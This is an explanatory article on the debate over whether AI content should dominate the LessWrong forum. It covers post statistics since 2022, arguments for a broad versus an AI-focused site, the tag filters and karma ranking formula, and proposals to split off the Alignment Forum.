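# Whether AI posts should dominate LessWrong

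## How AI became the main subject on LessWrong

LessWrong is an internet forum about human rationality, including how people form beliefs and make decisions, and how both go wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, founded it in March 2009 and republished essays there from Overcoming Bias, a blog he wrote with Robin Hanson. LessWrong's original description, as quoted on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, was a "community blog devoted to refining the art of human rationality". Since April 2022, it has had more posts about artificial intelligence than about any other subject. The people who run the site, the AI researchers who use it and its other readers have disagreed about whether that is a problem.

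Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit led by Oliver Habryka, runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a members-only venue for research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue goals compatible with human values. Habryka wrote in a December 2025 fundraising post for Lightcone that in 2017 an outsider could barely learn the field from public material, because its ideas spread mostly through conversation with a few researchers. The team created the Alignment Forum to address this. Every post there also appears on LessWrong and counts toward LessWrong's totals.

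Readers vote on posts, and the votes add up to a score called karma, which helps determine how long a post stays visible. Moderators also sort posts by subject. In April 2020 they settled on six broad labels, listed in LessWrong's *The Core Tags*: Rationality, AI (then called AI Alignment), World Modeling, World Optimization, Practical and Community. Site Meta was added later. World Modeling covers how the world is, including subjects such as history and science. World Optimization covers improving the world at large, and Practical covers improving one's own life. The moderators said they would decide which labels apply to each post, and some posts get more than one. Readers can filter posts by label.

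### An interest from the beginning

AI was a subject on LessWrong from early on. The 2020 guide to the core tags calls it a natural fit for the site, since AI and rationality are both about minds. The two overlap enough that moderators needed a rule for telling them apart: a Rationality post should interest someone who does not care about AI design or engineering. Raymond Arnold, a member of the LessWrong team who posts as Raemon, opened the debate with *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022). He similarly wrote that one way to study rationality is to ask how you would build an optimally rational mind from scratch.

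A commenter under Arnold's post went further, arguing that Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, known as the Sequences and regarded as the forum's founding texts, were meant both to raise the general standard of thinking and to draw promising people into AI safety. The commenter relied on Yudkowsky's early writings, in which his ideas about rationality grew out of thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. This is one reader's interpretation of Yudkowsky's motives, but even without it, AI clearly prompted much of the writing on LessWrong long before most of the writing was about AI.

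### The rise of 2022

When Arnold wrote in autumn 2022, the front page was often almost entirely AI. He had plotted the monthly number of posts under each core tag over the past couple of years, excluding posts with negative karma. During 2021, no core tag accounted for more than 30% of posts. In April 2022 the number of AI posts rose sharply, while most other tags stayed at about their old level. AI's share was even larger among posts above a higher karma threshold, which stay on the front page longer.

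The number of rationality posts held steady while the number of AI posts rose steeply. If regular writers had switched from rationality to AI, the rationality count should have fallen, unless new rationality writers replaced them. The AI posts therefore seem to have added to what the site already produced, coming from new writers or from old ones writing more. AI's share can rise a lot this way without other topics shrinking. If a month has 30 AI posts out of 100, and the AI posts double while the other 70 stay the same, AI has 60 posts out of 130, or 46%.

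One commenter put AI's share much lower, at about 25% of posts over the previous six months, which is below even the upper bound Arnold gave for 2021. The commenter did not explain the method, but several ordinary choices could produce a gap this large. Counting every post, including those with negative karma, would probably lower AI's share, since Arnold found that raising the karma threshold increased it. A six-month window that began before April would dilute the rise. Someone classifying posts by eye might also count a post about minds only as rationality, where a moderator would tag it as both rationality and AI. Tags can also be late. Another commenter complained that AI posts were reaching the front page without the AI tag, and was told that new posts wait a few hours for a moderator.

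Arnold's count is the better guide because he stated his rule and applied it month by month. But he showed AI's lead in 2022 on a graph and gave no percentage.

### What set it off

Arnold's own explanation began with two posts by Yudkowsky. "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", published in April, treated human survival of advanced AI as unlikely (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation). "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" followed a little later. Around the same time, Google announced PaLM, a large language model, and OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. Arnold's impression was that these events together made the danger feel real to many people, who then wrote posts while working out what they thought. He added that a slower cause was programmes that recruit and train alignment researchers, such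 as SERI MATS and Refine, which had begun to produce people who worked on the subject full time.

One commenter doubted the shock, pointing out that people in technical alignment already expected rapid progress and followed the major projects, so DALL-E 2 was unlikely to have startled an established researcher like Paul Christiano. That seems right about Christiano, but the extra posts may not have come from people like him. An alignment researcher in the same thread observed that many of the AI posts were by newcomers to the field or people only thinking of entering it.

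Newcomers also had a career reason to post. One commenter said aspiring researchers were being advised to write on LessWrong to get noticed and find a job or a team. An undergraduate reported writing six posts about AI safety in six months, after one post in the previous four years. The year's advances in AI had not much changed the student's views, but new funding and internships had appeared, and the student had started working on AI safety full time.

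Another commenter blamed the success of effective altruism, whose conferences in late February and March had been bringing people interested in AI to LessWrong. This commenter first thought the graph showed a jump in March, before Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity", which would have ruled out that post as the trigger. The commenter later corrected this, saying the jump came after the post.

A lower bar for membership in the Alignment Forum would not have reduced the number of AI posts on LessWrong, because everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong. A commenter who had looked at some recent AI posts found that only about 15% of their authors belonged to the Alignment Forum, and concluded that its high bar was pushing AI posts onto LessWrong.

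The timing suggests that events in April triggered the rise, but Arnold's monthly totals can't show which one, because "Death With Dignity", PaLM and DALL-E 2 all came out that month. "AGI Ruin" came out after the rise had started, so it may have prolonged it but did not begin it. Neither ChatGPT nor the growth in new users in 2023 can have started the rise. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, weeks after Arnold's post, and the growth in new users came later still.

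Training programmes and jobs explain why the level of AI posts stayed high better than they explain its abrupt rise. Covid-19 posts had also surged in 2020, but that surge passed. Alignment, unlike Covid-19, was becoming an occupation for a growing number of the site's writers. Still, money can't be the only explanation. Alex Flint, another commenter, named Open Philanthropy and FTX as two funders with more money to give than places to give it. AI posts continued after FTX collapsed in November 2022.

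### Counts since 2022

Nobody seems to have published yearly shares that continue Arnold's graph, so estimates for later years have to rely on cruder data. The largest source is a LessWrong tag list saved in August 2026, which shows 20,017 posts under AI, 8,043 under World Modeling, 5,966 under Rationality, 4,742 under Practical, 4,072 under World Optimization, 2,881 under Community and 995 under Site Meta.

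These totals cover the whole life of the site, and AI accounts for about 43% of all the core-tag labels. A post with several tags is counted under each, so there are fewer posts than labels, and AI's share of the labelled posts must be at least that high. This gives a rough lower bound on its share of all posts so far, but not its share of what people post now. If AI's share was 30% or less in 2021, it must have been above 43% in some other years.

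Counting posts by title gives a more direct but much smaller check. The count covers three sets of fifty posts: the newest up to 5 December 2023, from LessWrong's archive; the newest up to 16 June 2025, from its page for mid-June 2025; and the highest-scoring of 2025, from its ranking of posts by karma. A post counts as an AI post if its title is plainly about AI, and posts whose titles leave it unclear are set aside.

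| Fifty posts | Plainly about AI | Title leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Newest, to 5 December 2023 | 24 (48%) | 5 |
| Newest, to 16 June 2025 | 24 (48%) | 2 |
| Highest karma of 2025 | 27 (54%) | 4 |

AI made up roughly half of new posts on both occasions. The match between the two figures is partly luck. Each set of newest posts covers less than four days, and even a random sample of fifty would have a margin of error of about fourteen percentage points. A single author can also skew the share. Four of the AI posts from December 2023 are instalments of one long report by Joe Carlsmith on whether AIs might scheme against their developers. November 2025 would have been a worse month to sample, because a writing residency called Inkhaven helped push the number of posts from 477 to 749, by the count in *Metric Haven*, and its participants wrote nearly 30% of that month's total.

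The karma scores on the two pages of newest posts complicate Arnold's finding that AI's share of posts grows as the karma threshold rises. Of the 100 posts, 26 had at least 50 points, and only eight of those were clearly about AI, with another three debatable. But AI posts made up a small majority of the top fifty of 2025. These numbers are too small to show that readers' tastes have changed since 2022. They are consistent with a site where many of the year's biggest posts are about AI, but so are many technical posts that few people vote on.

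The narrower tags give some idea of what the AI posts are about. In August 2026 there were 1,572 posts under AI Risk, 1,493 under Interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models), 1,240 under Language Models and 1,132 under AI Governance, again with overlaps. *From Paperclips to Bombs* (2025), by David Harket and colleagues, looks more closely at how the discussion of risk changed. They collected posts tagged "ai-risk" and "alignment" from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release, and classified 884 of them as leaning towards "abstract" or "tangible" risk. Abstract risk means a future superintelligence that escapes control, as in the thought experiment of a machine that turns the world into paperclips. Tangible risk means harm that people could do with existing systems, such as writing malware or building bombs.

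To sort the posts, the group wrote 32 example sentences for each kind and had a language model measure how similar each post's text was to them. On a test sample of 40 posts, the method agreed with the human coders' joint verdict 85% of the time. The share of posts classed as tangible rose from 28.5% before ChatGPT to 39.5% after it. Harket thinks this increase is probably overstated, because many posts mix the two kinds, but stricter versions of the analysis also found a shift, along with a weaker one after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Most authors wrote about both kinds, so the change does not seem to come from one group of authors replacing another.

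Even the stricter versions of the method may count a change of vocabulary as part of the shift, because at least one of the model sentences for tangible risk mentions ChatGPT, a word that posts written before its release could not match. The study also does not explain the rise of April 2022, which falls in the middle of its "before" period. Its sample includes no posts on other subjects, so it cannot show what share of LessWrong was about AI.

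## The case for AI as the main subject and the case for a general forum

Nearly everyone in this dispute agrees that AI matters. Arnold, who warned about the amount of AI content on the front page, wrote in *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* that alignment seemed to him the most urgent problem in the world, and that he wasn't sure he wanted to steer anyone away from it. In *LW Filter Tags (Rationality/World Modeling now promoted in Latest Posts)* (2023), Ruby, his colleague on the LessWrong team, shared his worry but welcomed the growth in AI posts. Both still wanted other subjects on the front page, partly because they thought a broad forum would also be better at AI.

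### The case for a forum mostly about AI

If advanced AI could end human life, the many people on LessWrong who can think carefully about it have an obvious reason to work on it. That reason gives weaker support for filling the forum with AI posts, because a problem's importance doesn't make every additional post about it valuable. Once the front page has thirty posts on alignment, a reader may learn more from one good post on container shipping, a subject Arnold was pleased to see on the site, than from another on alignment.

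AI's share of posts also reflects what members want to write about. Arnold thought moving the posts to another site would leave members just as preoccupied with AI. One commenter added that AI gives people more to write about because there is news every week. Rationality, the commenter said, moves slowly, and the Sequences already cover standard topics such as cognitive biases (systematic errors in human judgement). If that is right, AI would get more posts even on a forum whose members cared equally about AI and rationality.

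Habryka has given evidence that the AI writing is useful. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), a fundraising post, he wrote that by 2020 many people could get started in alignment by spending 20 to 30 hours on the best LessWrong posts, whereas in 2017 it took more than 200 hours at best. He quoted DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah, who said in 2020 that the Alignment Forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10". Habryka also said that most of the high-quality alignment research on LessWrong appears nowhere else. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had told him in 2021 that the site made MIRI's staff more comfortable publishing useful but unpolished writing.

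Habryka was asking for money and chose the testimonials himself. A bigger problem is that these gains came before April 2022, while most LessWrong posts were still about subjects other than AI. They show that the site could be very useful to alignment researchers without AI dominating it, but not whether the many AI posts that followed were as useful.

Some readers come to LessWrong mainly or only for AI. One, who had been on the site since the beginning, came almost entirely for AI, preferred the site's software to Reddit's, and enjoyed the company of thoughtful people they often disagreed with. Another, who could not post on the Alignment Forum, was annoyed at having to scroll past everything else and disliked attempts to suppress the site's "AI flavour". A third used LessWrong every day for AI and saw the other posts as a temptation to procrastinate. In *How do you feel about LessWrong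 these days*, a feedback thread from December 2023, one reader named AI safety as the main draw. Posts on other subjects make the site less useful to these readers, though filters can reduce the problem.

An alignment researcher who read LessWrong mainly for links to academic papers thought it was fine that so many of the AI posts came from beginners, because beginners need somewhere to post and get their questions answered. The Alignment Forum cannot easily provide this because its membership is restricted.

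AI also has an old connection to the study of minds. One commenter took this to an extreme, claiming that AI *is* rationality. The commenter argued that machine-learning systems reduce their errors by following the data, which people can't do reliably, so anyone who wants good decisions should build machines to make them. The commenter thought that a world of rational people without AI would be only somewhat better than the present one, and that medicine would still advance very slowly. Another user replied that regulation causes much of the delay in medicine, and that people could regulate more rationally.

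The extreme version leaves out the people who must decide what AI is for and when to trust it. A modest version is more convincing. One reader wanted to hide the technical posts from the Alignment Forum but keep the other AI posts, because they often contained interesting ideas about the human brain or comparisons with everyday life. For such a reader, some AI posts are also about how to think. This is a good reason to welcome posts about how minds work, but a weak reason to welcome posts on AI governance.

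### What a broader forum might protect

Arnold admitted that part of his worry was hard to put into words. He believed that something good happens when a group explores many topics, and that people with other things to offer may leave if they arrive and see only AI. He did not expect the site to lose this benefit immediately, which makes his claim hard to test, since a few years without visible damage would not refute it.

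AI posts could crowd out other subjects even though a website has unlimited room, and commenters suggested two ways this might happen. One, who had no interest in following the technical AI arguments, felt skittish about posting on other subjects because so few people seemed to be doing it. Another thought the "semi-professionalized flavor" of the AI posts discouraged playful and exploratory writing on the rest of the site. But rationality posts did not become rarer in 2022, so if this was happening, it was either slow or offset by new writers.

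The complaint came up again in June 2025, when the pseudonymous user sunwillrise wrote in *sunwillrise's Shortform* (2024), a page of short posts begun in August 2024, that the site had once covered a wide range of topics out of curiosity and was now mostly AI. The well-known essayist gwern replied that the original LessWrong had been closer to Hacker News, a general discussion site for technology, than to the Alignment Forum. According to gwern, people had been happy to discuss a new analysis of unreliable psychology research, or a dubious Russian drug for the brain, because they thought AGI was more than forty years away. As they came to expect it sooner, LessWrong "had to narrow down in scope" and lost some diversity. gwern had about eleven web pages on cat psychology and saw little point in submitting them to the current site, although readers of the old one would probably have loved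 them.

Ruby disagreed that the scope had narrowed, replying that the team had done a lot to preserve it but many people had come for AI or become interested in it since. Both accounts can be true, because the moderators can welcome posts about cats even if a writer sees no audience for them. gwern's case is still weak evidence that AI drives writers away, because gwern had moved to a personal website mainly for other reasons, including control over its design, and saw a shortage of good new writers all over the internet.

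Ruby also hoped that people did not think of LessWrong as merely an "AI website", but lesswronguser123 replied that many people in tech circles online do. A commenter in 2022 argued that AI safety gets much of its legitimacy from LessWrong's reputation as a place to learn rationality and self-improvement, and that people already working in the field don't notice this benefit. If so, an all-AI LessWrong could make the field less credible to outsiders. But the commenter was relying on personal experience, and that reputation could just as easily put some outsiders off.

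### Ruby's argument from the forum's mission

When the LessWrong team gave rationality and World Modeling posts a small default boost in January 2023, Ruby explained that the site's core mission is to perfect the art of human rationality and make intellectual progress, particularly on the world's most important problems. In Ruby's view, AI is currently one of those problems, but if something else were the great problem, Ruby would hope to see LessWrong focus on that.

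This is a good reason not to define the forum by AI, but it doesn't show that AI has too large a share today. A forum that follows the most important problem should be full of AI posts for as long as AI is that problem, just as LessWrong was full of Covid-19 posts for a while in 2020. Ruby's argument does support keeping the ability to change subject. A site that had lost all its readers and writers on biology or economics would struggle to respond well if the next emergency came from one of those fields.

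Garrett Baker, another participant in the 2025 thread, thought LessWrong no longer really aimed to refine the art of rationality. He thought it had become more interested in applying rationality and scholarship to particular fields, most often AI, and seeing what general lessons emerge. If he is right, comparing the number of AI posts with the number of rationality posts is misleading, because the site's work on rationality may now happen in careful AI posts.

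Ruby's second argument was that successful solutions to alignment would probably come from people who have studied broadly, though Ruby admitted to not being the best qualified person to judge. This is plausible, since alignment touches on computer science, philosophy and economics. But Ruby gave no examples, and researchers can study broadly outside LessWrong. A forum with posts on many subjects would help most with things that specialists would not think to look up.

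Habryka made a related claim in 2024, writing that most cognitive skills are general, so Lightcone hires the best generalists it can find and assigns them to whatever needs doing. For example, the people who built LessWrong went on to manage a year-long, $6 million renovation of Lighthaven, Lightcone's conference site in Berkeley. This supports Ruby's view if general skill comes from broad study. But some people may just learn quickly, and Lightcone would then do well by hiring them regardless of what they had read.

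### Does alignment research need the Sequences?

Arnold thought AI needed rationality in particular. He wrote that much online discussion of AI is very confused, that many questions about AI are deeply philosophical, and that some are political in a way that makes people reason badly. He described rationality as a tool for problems that nobody yet knows how to solve, and alignment is one of them. He thought the site's members had an advantage in alignment only because of its culture of reasoning. He mentioned that one prominent AI researcher he knew disagreed.

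Another commenter was content for everything on LessWrong to serve alignment in the end, but wanted room for basic questions, such as how people know what they value and what it means for something to be aligned. A forum that skipped those questions could make fast progress on the wrong problem.

Disagreement was sharper over Arnold's recommendation that anyone who stays in the alignment community for long should eventually read all of *Rationality: A-Z*, the collected Sequences, which has about 400 posts. One commenter guessed that telling every alignment researcher to do this does more harm than good. The commenter wrote that some people had clearly benefited, but that the community overrates the Sequences because it selects so strongly for people who liked them. The commenter had not read most of them, and had been encouraging talented friends to work on AI risk. The commenter said that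 all of those friends reasoned very well, but not all of them liked rationalist writing.

This kind of selection would make the Sequences look more necessary than they are. If most people enter a field through one set of essays, most of its good researchers will have read them, even if the essays made no one better at research. The commenter's few friends can show that some people reason well without the Sequences, but they can't show whether those people would have gained from reading them.

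One commenter replied that nobody can say for certain who is making useful contributions, because nobody has aligned a superintelligence. The commenter would therefore put more trust in judges who had read the Sequences. This assumes that reading them improves a person's judgement, which is what the two commenters were arguing about. Joseph Bloom took a middle position. He would bet that the Sequences help overall, though perhaps less for people from academic backgrounds. He also thought machine-learning engineers might gain less from them than researchers who work on the concepts of alignment. He suggested polling researchers, which would be a better guide than the opinions of anyone's friends.

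The long-standing reader who visited LessWrong almost only for AI raised a different objection. This critic called the Sequences well written but "tragically flawed" because they were overconfident about how the brain works. The critic argued that Yudkowsky had drawn on the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who described the mind as a collection of specialised mechanisms, each of which evolved to solve a particular problem. If the brain works this way, AI researchers have little to learn from it and should look to mathematics and formal reasoning. The rival view is that the brain runs a few simple, general learning methods and develops its specialised abilities from experience. The critic thought the success of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, proved the rival view right.

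The critic thought the mistake had spread to the arguments for AI risk. Yudkowsky's essay "Value is Fragile" treats human values as complex and easy to lose, and "The Design Space of Minds in General" treats human minds as a tiny fraction of all possible minds. The critic argued that both ideas come from the same picture of the brain, and that AI safety researchers have been slow to drop them because so many of them learned from the Sequences.

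Another user asked the critic to name a passage that depends on the faulty picture. The critic pointed to an essay that opens with a quotation from Tooby and Cosmides, to Yudkowsky's comments on their work, and to a 2007 paper he wrote on AI. The user answered that this showed what Yudkowsky had read but refuted nothing in the essay. The critic replied that the aim was to trace an influence, and later said that the flaws were in the background assumptions and their effect on thinking about AI. The critic said the Sequences were fine as self-help and as the foundation of a community.

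That concession preserves most of Arnold's case. Advice on noticing one's own biases can be sound whether those biases evolved separately or came from general learning. Deep learning is also weaker evidence about the brain than the critic claimed. It shows that general methods can learn vision and language from enough data, which makes the rival view more believable, but machines can learn these abilities differently from people. Human values could be hard to specify under either theory.

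The criticism is a stronger objection to Arnold's idea of a special advantage in AI. Another commenter said Yudkowsky had made severe mistakes because he didn't anticipate neural networks. If a founder so concerned with good reasoning could misjudge the field's main technology, good reasoning is no substitute for technical knowledge. LessWrong's readers may have done better than its founder, since Habryka lists an early interest in deep learning among the site's successes. Arnold thought the Sequences were in some sense out of date, because they answered mistakes people were making twenty years earlier, and he wanted someone to build a newer foundation.

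### Who would write the rationality posts?

Arnold had a doubt about his own side. He did not want a site "flooded with mediocre rationality content", and thought a lot of writing on rationality was ungrounded and felt pleasantly insightful without having much substance. He most wanted rationality posts from people whose serious thinking had led to serious accomplishments, but on LessWrong those people were increasingly working on AI.

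When a commenter asked what he meant by accomplishment, Arnold said that any reasonably hard project would do if the writer had learned something from it. He was happy for inexperienced people to write about rationality if they felt like it, but he did not want to correct the balance by getting "a bunch of college students" to write up untested ideas.

A year later, a participant in the December 2023 feedback thread who wanted more work on the art of rationality said that very few recent posts matched the old essays by Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander. Another had spent years trying to write a more advanced successor to the Sequences and had come to think that a series of blog posts was the wrong form. These are individual opinions, but they fit Arnold's diagnosis. Giving rationality posts more prominence can help readers find good ones, but it does little about a shortage of people able to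 write them.

World Modeling is probably an easier way to broaden the site. Arnold asked for more "fact posts", in which a writer explores how one part of the world works, and for experts to explain things about their fields that others might not know. He gave Martin Sustrik's account of the Swiss political system as an example. Someone who knows a lot about Switzerland can write such a post without having discovered a better way to think.

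### Habryka on what LessWrong is good for

Habryka's fundraising posts address the balance of subjects indirectly, through his criteria for judging the site. In 2024 he asked whether LessWrong influences important decision-makers and whether it makes its readers and writers saner. He expected most of the site's impact to come from a very small number of people learning something crucial, and his examples were about AI, such as a scientist like Geoffrey Hinton becoming worried about extinction. He also believed that LessWrong's ideas had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, which he listed as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI. Outside AI, he cited Dominic Cummings, once the British prime minister's chief adviser, who had talked about how a LessWrong post affected the government's response to Covid-19.

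Habryka judged whether the site makes people saner by whether the things it noticed early turned out to be important, a measure he admitted was imperfect. He listed its successes as AI, deep learning, cryptocurrency, the failure of many published scientific findings to replicate, Covid-19 and prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The list leaves out the misses, so it can't show how good LessWrong's judgement is overall. But it does give a practical reason to cover many topics, because a forum that had discussed only AI would have missed most of these.

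By December 2025, when he was raising money again, Habryka had put AI at the centre of Lightcone's work. The best way he knew to improve the world was to help more people realise that AI would be a big deal, probably quite soon, and to tell decision-makers what their plans were likely to lead to. LessWrong could pursue that goal by publishing mostly about AI, or by being a general forum if Ruby is right that the best ideas about alignment will come from people who have studied many other subjects.

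## Filters, default weights and proposals to split the site

Covid-19 took over LessWrong's front page before AI did. By mid-March 2020 half of all new posts were about it, and the team rushed out a tagging system with a single tag so that readers could manage them. About a month later, Ruby's *[Site Meta] Feature Update* (2020) announced tags for other subjects, including the core tags. Readers could now choose how much of each subject they saw in Latest Posts, from "Never" to "Exclusively".

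The filter outlasted the surge of Covid-19 posts. By autumn 2022, readers could use it to see fewer AI posts, or only AI posts, but many didn't know about it. In the comments under *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days*, one long-standing reader asked for a way to rank posts by tag and was delighted to learn that it already existed. Another had found about three "customize" options on the site, but not the right one. A third was annoyed at having spent so much time scrolling past posts on other subjects before discovering the filter.

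### The settings of January 2023

In January 2023 the team made the filter easier to find by putting a row of tag buttons below the Latest Posts heading. As Ruby explained in *LW Filter Tags (Rationality/World Modeling now promoted in Latest Posts)*, a reader can set any tag to Hidden, which removes its posts from the list. Reduced ranks them as if they had half their karma, and Promoted ranks them as if they had 25 more points. Readers can also enter their own number, which the site multiplies by the post's karma if it is below one and adds to the karma if it is above one.

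The team also gave posts tagged Rationality or World Modeling 10 extra points by default, as a reminder of the site's mission. Anyone who had already set their own filters kept them.

Arnold had said a few months earlier that the team might lower AI posts directly instead. One commenter, who had set AI to −25 and Rationality to +25, advised against making that the default. The commenter thought a newcomer who saw AI marked down would get the wrong impression, so it was better to raise the other subjects. The two approaches can produce similar lists, but a default penalty on AI posts would look odd on a site that hosts much of the world's alignment discussion.

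### How karma and age determine the order

Latest Posts uses a formula borrowed from Hacker News, which Ruby set out in *Take the wheel, Shoggoth!* (2024):

score = karma / (age + b)^a

Here *a* and *b* are constants. A larger *a* makes posts sink faster, and *b* stops a new post from getting an enormous score just because its age is close to zero. The tag settings change a post's karma before the site divides it by age.

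Posts of the same age have the same denominator, so only adjusted karma affects their order. Under the default boost, a Rationality post with 20 karma ranks as if it had 30, level with an AI post that has 30. For a reader who sets AI to Reduced, an AI post with 60 karma also ranks as if it had 30.

| Actual karma | Default boost (+10) | Promoted (+25) | Reduced (half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 45 | 10 |
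| 60 | 70 | 85 | 30 |
| 150 | 160 | 175 | 75 |

The default boost raises a 20-karma post's score by half but a 150-karma post's by only 7%. Suppose that *a* is 1, *b* is two hours, and a post drops off the visible list when its score falls below 2. A 20-karma post would then stay on the list for 8 hours without the boost and 13 with it, while a 150-karma post would stay for 73 hours without it and 78 with it. Both gain five hours, but the proportional increase is much larger for the 20-karma post. With a larger *a*, the 150-karma post would gain less time than the 20-karma one.

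The fixed bonus is in tension with Arnold's worry about mediocre rationality writing, because it helps low-karma posts most. A Rationality post with 5 karma ranks as if it had 15. The bonus also gives new posts more time to find readers, which may help an unknown writer. A multiplier would instead have favoured the rationality posts that readers already liked. Multiplying by 1.5 turns 20 karma into 30, as the bonus does, but it turns 150 into 225.

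In 2022, one commenter, apparently speaking for the team, thought the site should probably switch from fixed bonuses to multipliers. Another pointed out that multipliers backfire when karma is negative. If a reader strongly boosts five topics and a post on all five has −1 karma, multiplying pushes the post further down, even though this reader is the person most likely to want it. Someone replied that the site could leave negative scores unchanged.

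Another participant noticed that large bonuses leave high-karma posts with little advantage over other promoted posts. If a reader who wants only AI posts adds 1,000 points to each, two posts with 10 and 100 karma count as 1,010 and 1,100, and age largely decides their order. Multiplying by 100 would lift both posts above everything else and keep the second post's score ten times the first's. Ruby agreed in January 2023 that multipliers would be better for both promoting and demoting posts. Promotion still worked by addition for historical reasons, and Ruby didn't think changing it was worth the developers' time.

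### Posts that arrived without tags

A tag filter can't hide an AI post that has no AI tag. One reader put a karma penalty on AI, raised it to the maximum, and finally hid the tag, but AI posts kept appearing. The reader would add the missing tags by hand and refresh the page, and was starting to resent using the site. Because the ranking formula favours new posts, AI posts were easiest to see while they were still waiting for a moderator to tag them. The filter also missed some posts that had a machine-learning tag but no AI tag.

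A commenter suggested having a language model decide whether each post was about AI. The reply was that this could work but would take a lot of developer time up front, and the team first planned to prompt authors to tag their own posts. By January 2023 the team had an automatic tagger, built by a developer who goes by jimrandomh. Its tags appear in a post's history under an account called TagWrong. Ruby was impressed by the tagger's accuracy, though the announcement gave no error rate.

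Extending the tagger to narrower subjects was harder. To learn a tag, a model needs examples of posts that should have it and posts that shouldn't, and the team had no good way to identify the latter. A post on LessWrong may lack a tag because someone decided it didn't apply or because nobody considered it. The core tags mostly avoid this problem because moderators make sure that almost every post has at least one.

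Even with perfect tagging, the filters would miss some posts and mentions. One reader who had hidden AI posts still came across mentions of AI in posts on other subjects. The filters did not apply to the separate list of posts that moderators pick as especially good, so a reader who set Rationality to −1,000 still saw rationality posts there. Another user, who visited about once a month and caught up through a weekly archive page, found that tag penalties didn't work on that page. Someone who read LessWrong through an RSS feed, which sends new posts to a separate reading program, skipped most of the posts and asked for a feed without AI.

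### Other ways of promoting rationality

Arnold wanted LessWrong to encourage rationality regardless of what people were posting. As an "emergency injection of rationality", the team asked Duncan Sabien to turn the handbook of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, into a month-long series of posts. Commissioning posts was expensive, so the team mostly worked on promoting older writing.

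The team made a short selection from the Sequences, called Sequences Highlights, which a newcomer could read in a weekend. It also built a spotlight at the top of the front page that automatically rotates through good older series. The team had tried featuring such series in 2017 but kept forgetting to change them. For a time, random recommendations from the archive came only from Rationality and World Modeling. Arnold wasn't sure this made sense in the long run, and one commenter proposed applying the restriction two-thirds of the time. The team also rewrote the About page to explain why the site had so much AI content.

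One admiring reader hadn't noticed that these changes were part of a strategy. When asked whether the changes had worked, the reader said they probably hadn't had much effect, but also mentioned trying not to browse the site at random. Another commenter thought the effort was too small, arguing that writing takes a lot of time and so the team would have to offer writers more. This commenter said the team's free proofreading service was one of the main things that had persuaded them to post.

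### Why the AI posts stayed on LessWrong

People often asked Arnold why the team didn't put all the AI content on the Alignment Forum. He answered that the Alignment Forum was meant to be a selection of especially good work, which researchers could link to professionally without having to explain the unrelated and sometimes strange topics on LessWrong. Most of the discussion was meant to happen on LessWrong.

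The Alignment Forum had been selective from the start. In a discussion of *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, someone who helped set up the forum recalled that almost none of the researchers they consulted wanted to join an open forum, because they expected low quality. According to *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), the forum's own guide, it had 50 to 100 members who could post without review. They could also promote other people's posts from LessWrong. Even very good professional alignment work did not guarantee membership. Since August 2021, non-members have been able to submit posts directly. These appear on LessWrong immediately, while the Alignment Forum takes up to three days to accept or reject them.

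Moving the AI posts to the forum would have meant either leaving out many of them or making the forum less selective. One commenter estimated that only 15% of the authors were members, so the rest would have needed admission or review. The commenter gave no sample size, but even if the share were twice as high, most authors would not be members. The commenter also wanted the forum to admit more people, with different grades of membership, which could have given more alignment researchers a professional outlet.

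An alignment researcher doubted that the forum was as presentable as Arnold suggested. The researcher thought a policymaker or mainstream machine-learning researcher would quickly see that members could say very unconventional things without anyone objecting, and that some of the most popular posts were among the most unconventional. A student who mostly wanted AI content still valued being able to show outsiders a site with high standards. A forum about one subject is easier to explain than one that also covers dating and the Swiss constitution, even if some of its posts look strange to outsiders.

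### Proposals to split the site

One commenter saw "only one clean solution", which was to let anyone post on the Alignment Forum, stop its posts from appearing automatically on LessWrong, and have LessWrong nudge people to publish AI posts on the Forum. Rationality, AI and effective altruism would each have their own site, and authors could still cross-post. The commenter admitted that getting AI writers to change their habits would be hard. Another reader, interested mainly in progress and in applying science to human problems, feared missing relevant AI posts if those posts moved.

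Others preferred to keep one site and divide it into subforums. The reader who kept finding untagged AI posts thought it was silly to put everything in one stream when most people were unhappy with it, and imagined a front page where visitors could say whether they wanted AI. The alignment researcher suggested a selective subforum for rationality rather than for AI, so that beginners could keep posting about AI on the main site. One participant warned that people would sort themselves into sections and say they liked it, but that LessWrong would lose some of the richness that comes from doing several things in one place.

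A reply to the subforum proposals explained that they don't settle much, because someone still has to decide what appears at lesswrong.com, and most people want a reasonable balance there. The plan for separate sites has the same problem. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share their software and database, so "moving" a post between them is largely a decision about where to display it. A few commenters suggested asking new users to choose a stream when they sign up. This would let new users decide for themselves, but it leaves open what to show visitors who have no account.

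In 2023, while the team was working out stricter rules for new users, a commenter proposed a two-tier Alignment Forum. The top section would keep the existing standard, and a clearly labelled lower section would accept any alignment post good enough for LessWrong. LessWrong could then hide more AI content by default, beginners would have a more professional-looking place to post, and existing members would lose nothing. The commenter hadn't thought it through very carefully, but it's the most promising of these plans because it keeps the selective list that the researchers wanted. LessWrong would still have to hide posts that many of its readers come for.

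### The Alignment Forum since 2023

The team was itself considering larger changes. In the same period, one member wished alignment researchers had another forum, so that the team would be freer to shape a culture with shared assumptions. This person expected changes within months and mentioned renaming the Alignment Forum, closing it and letting others fill the gap, or starting a broader forum.

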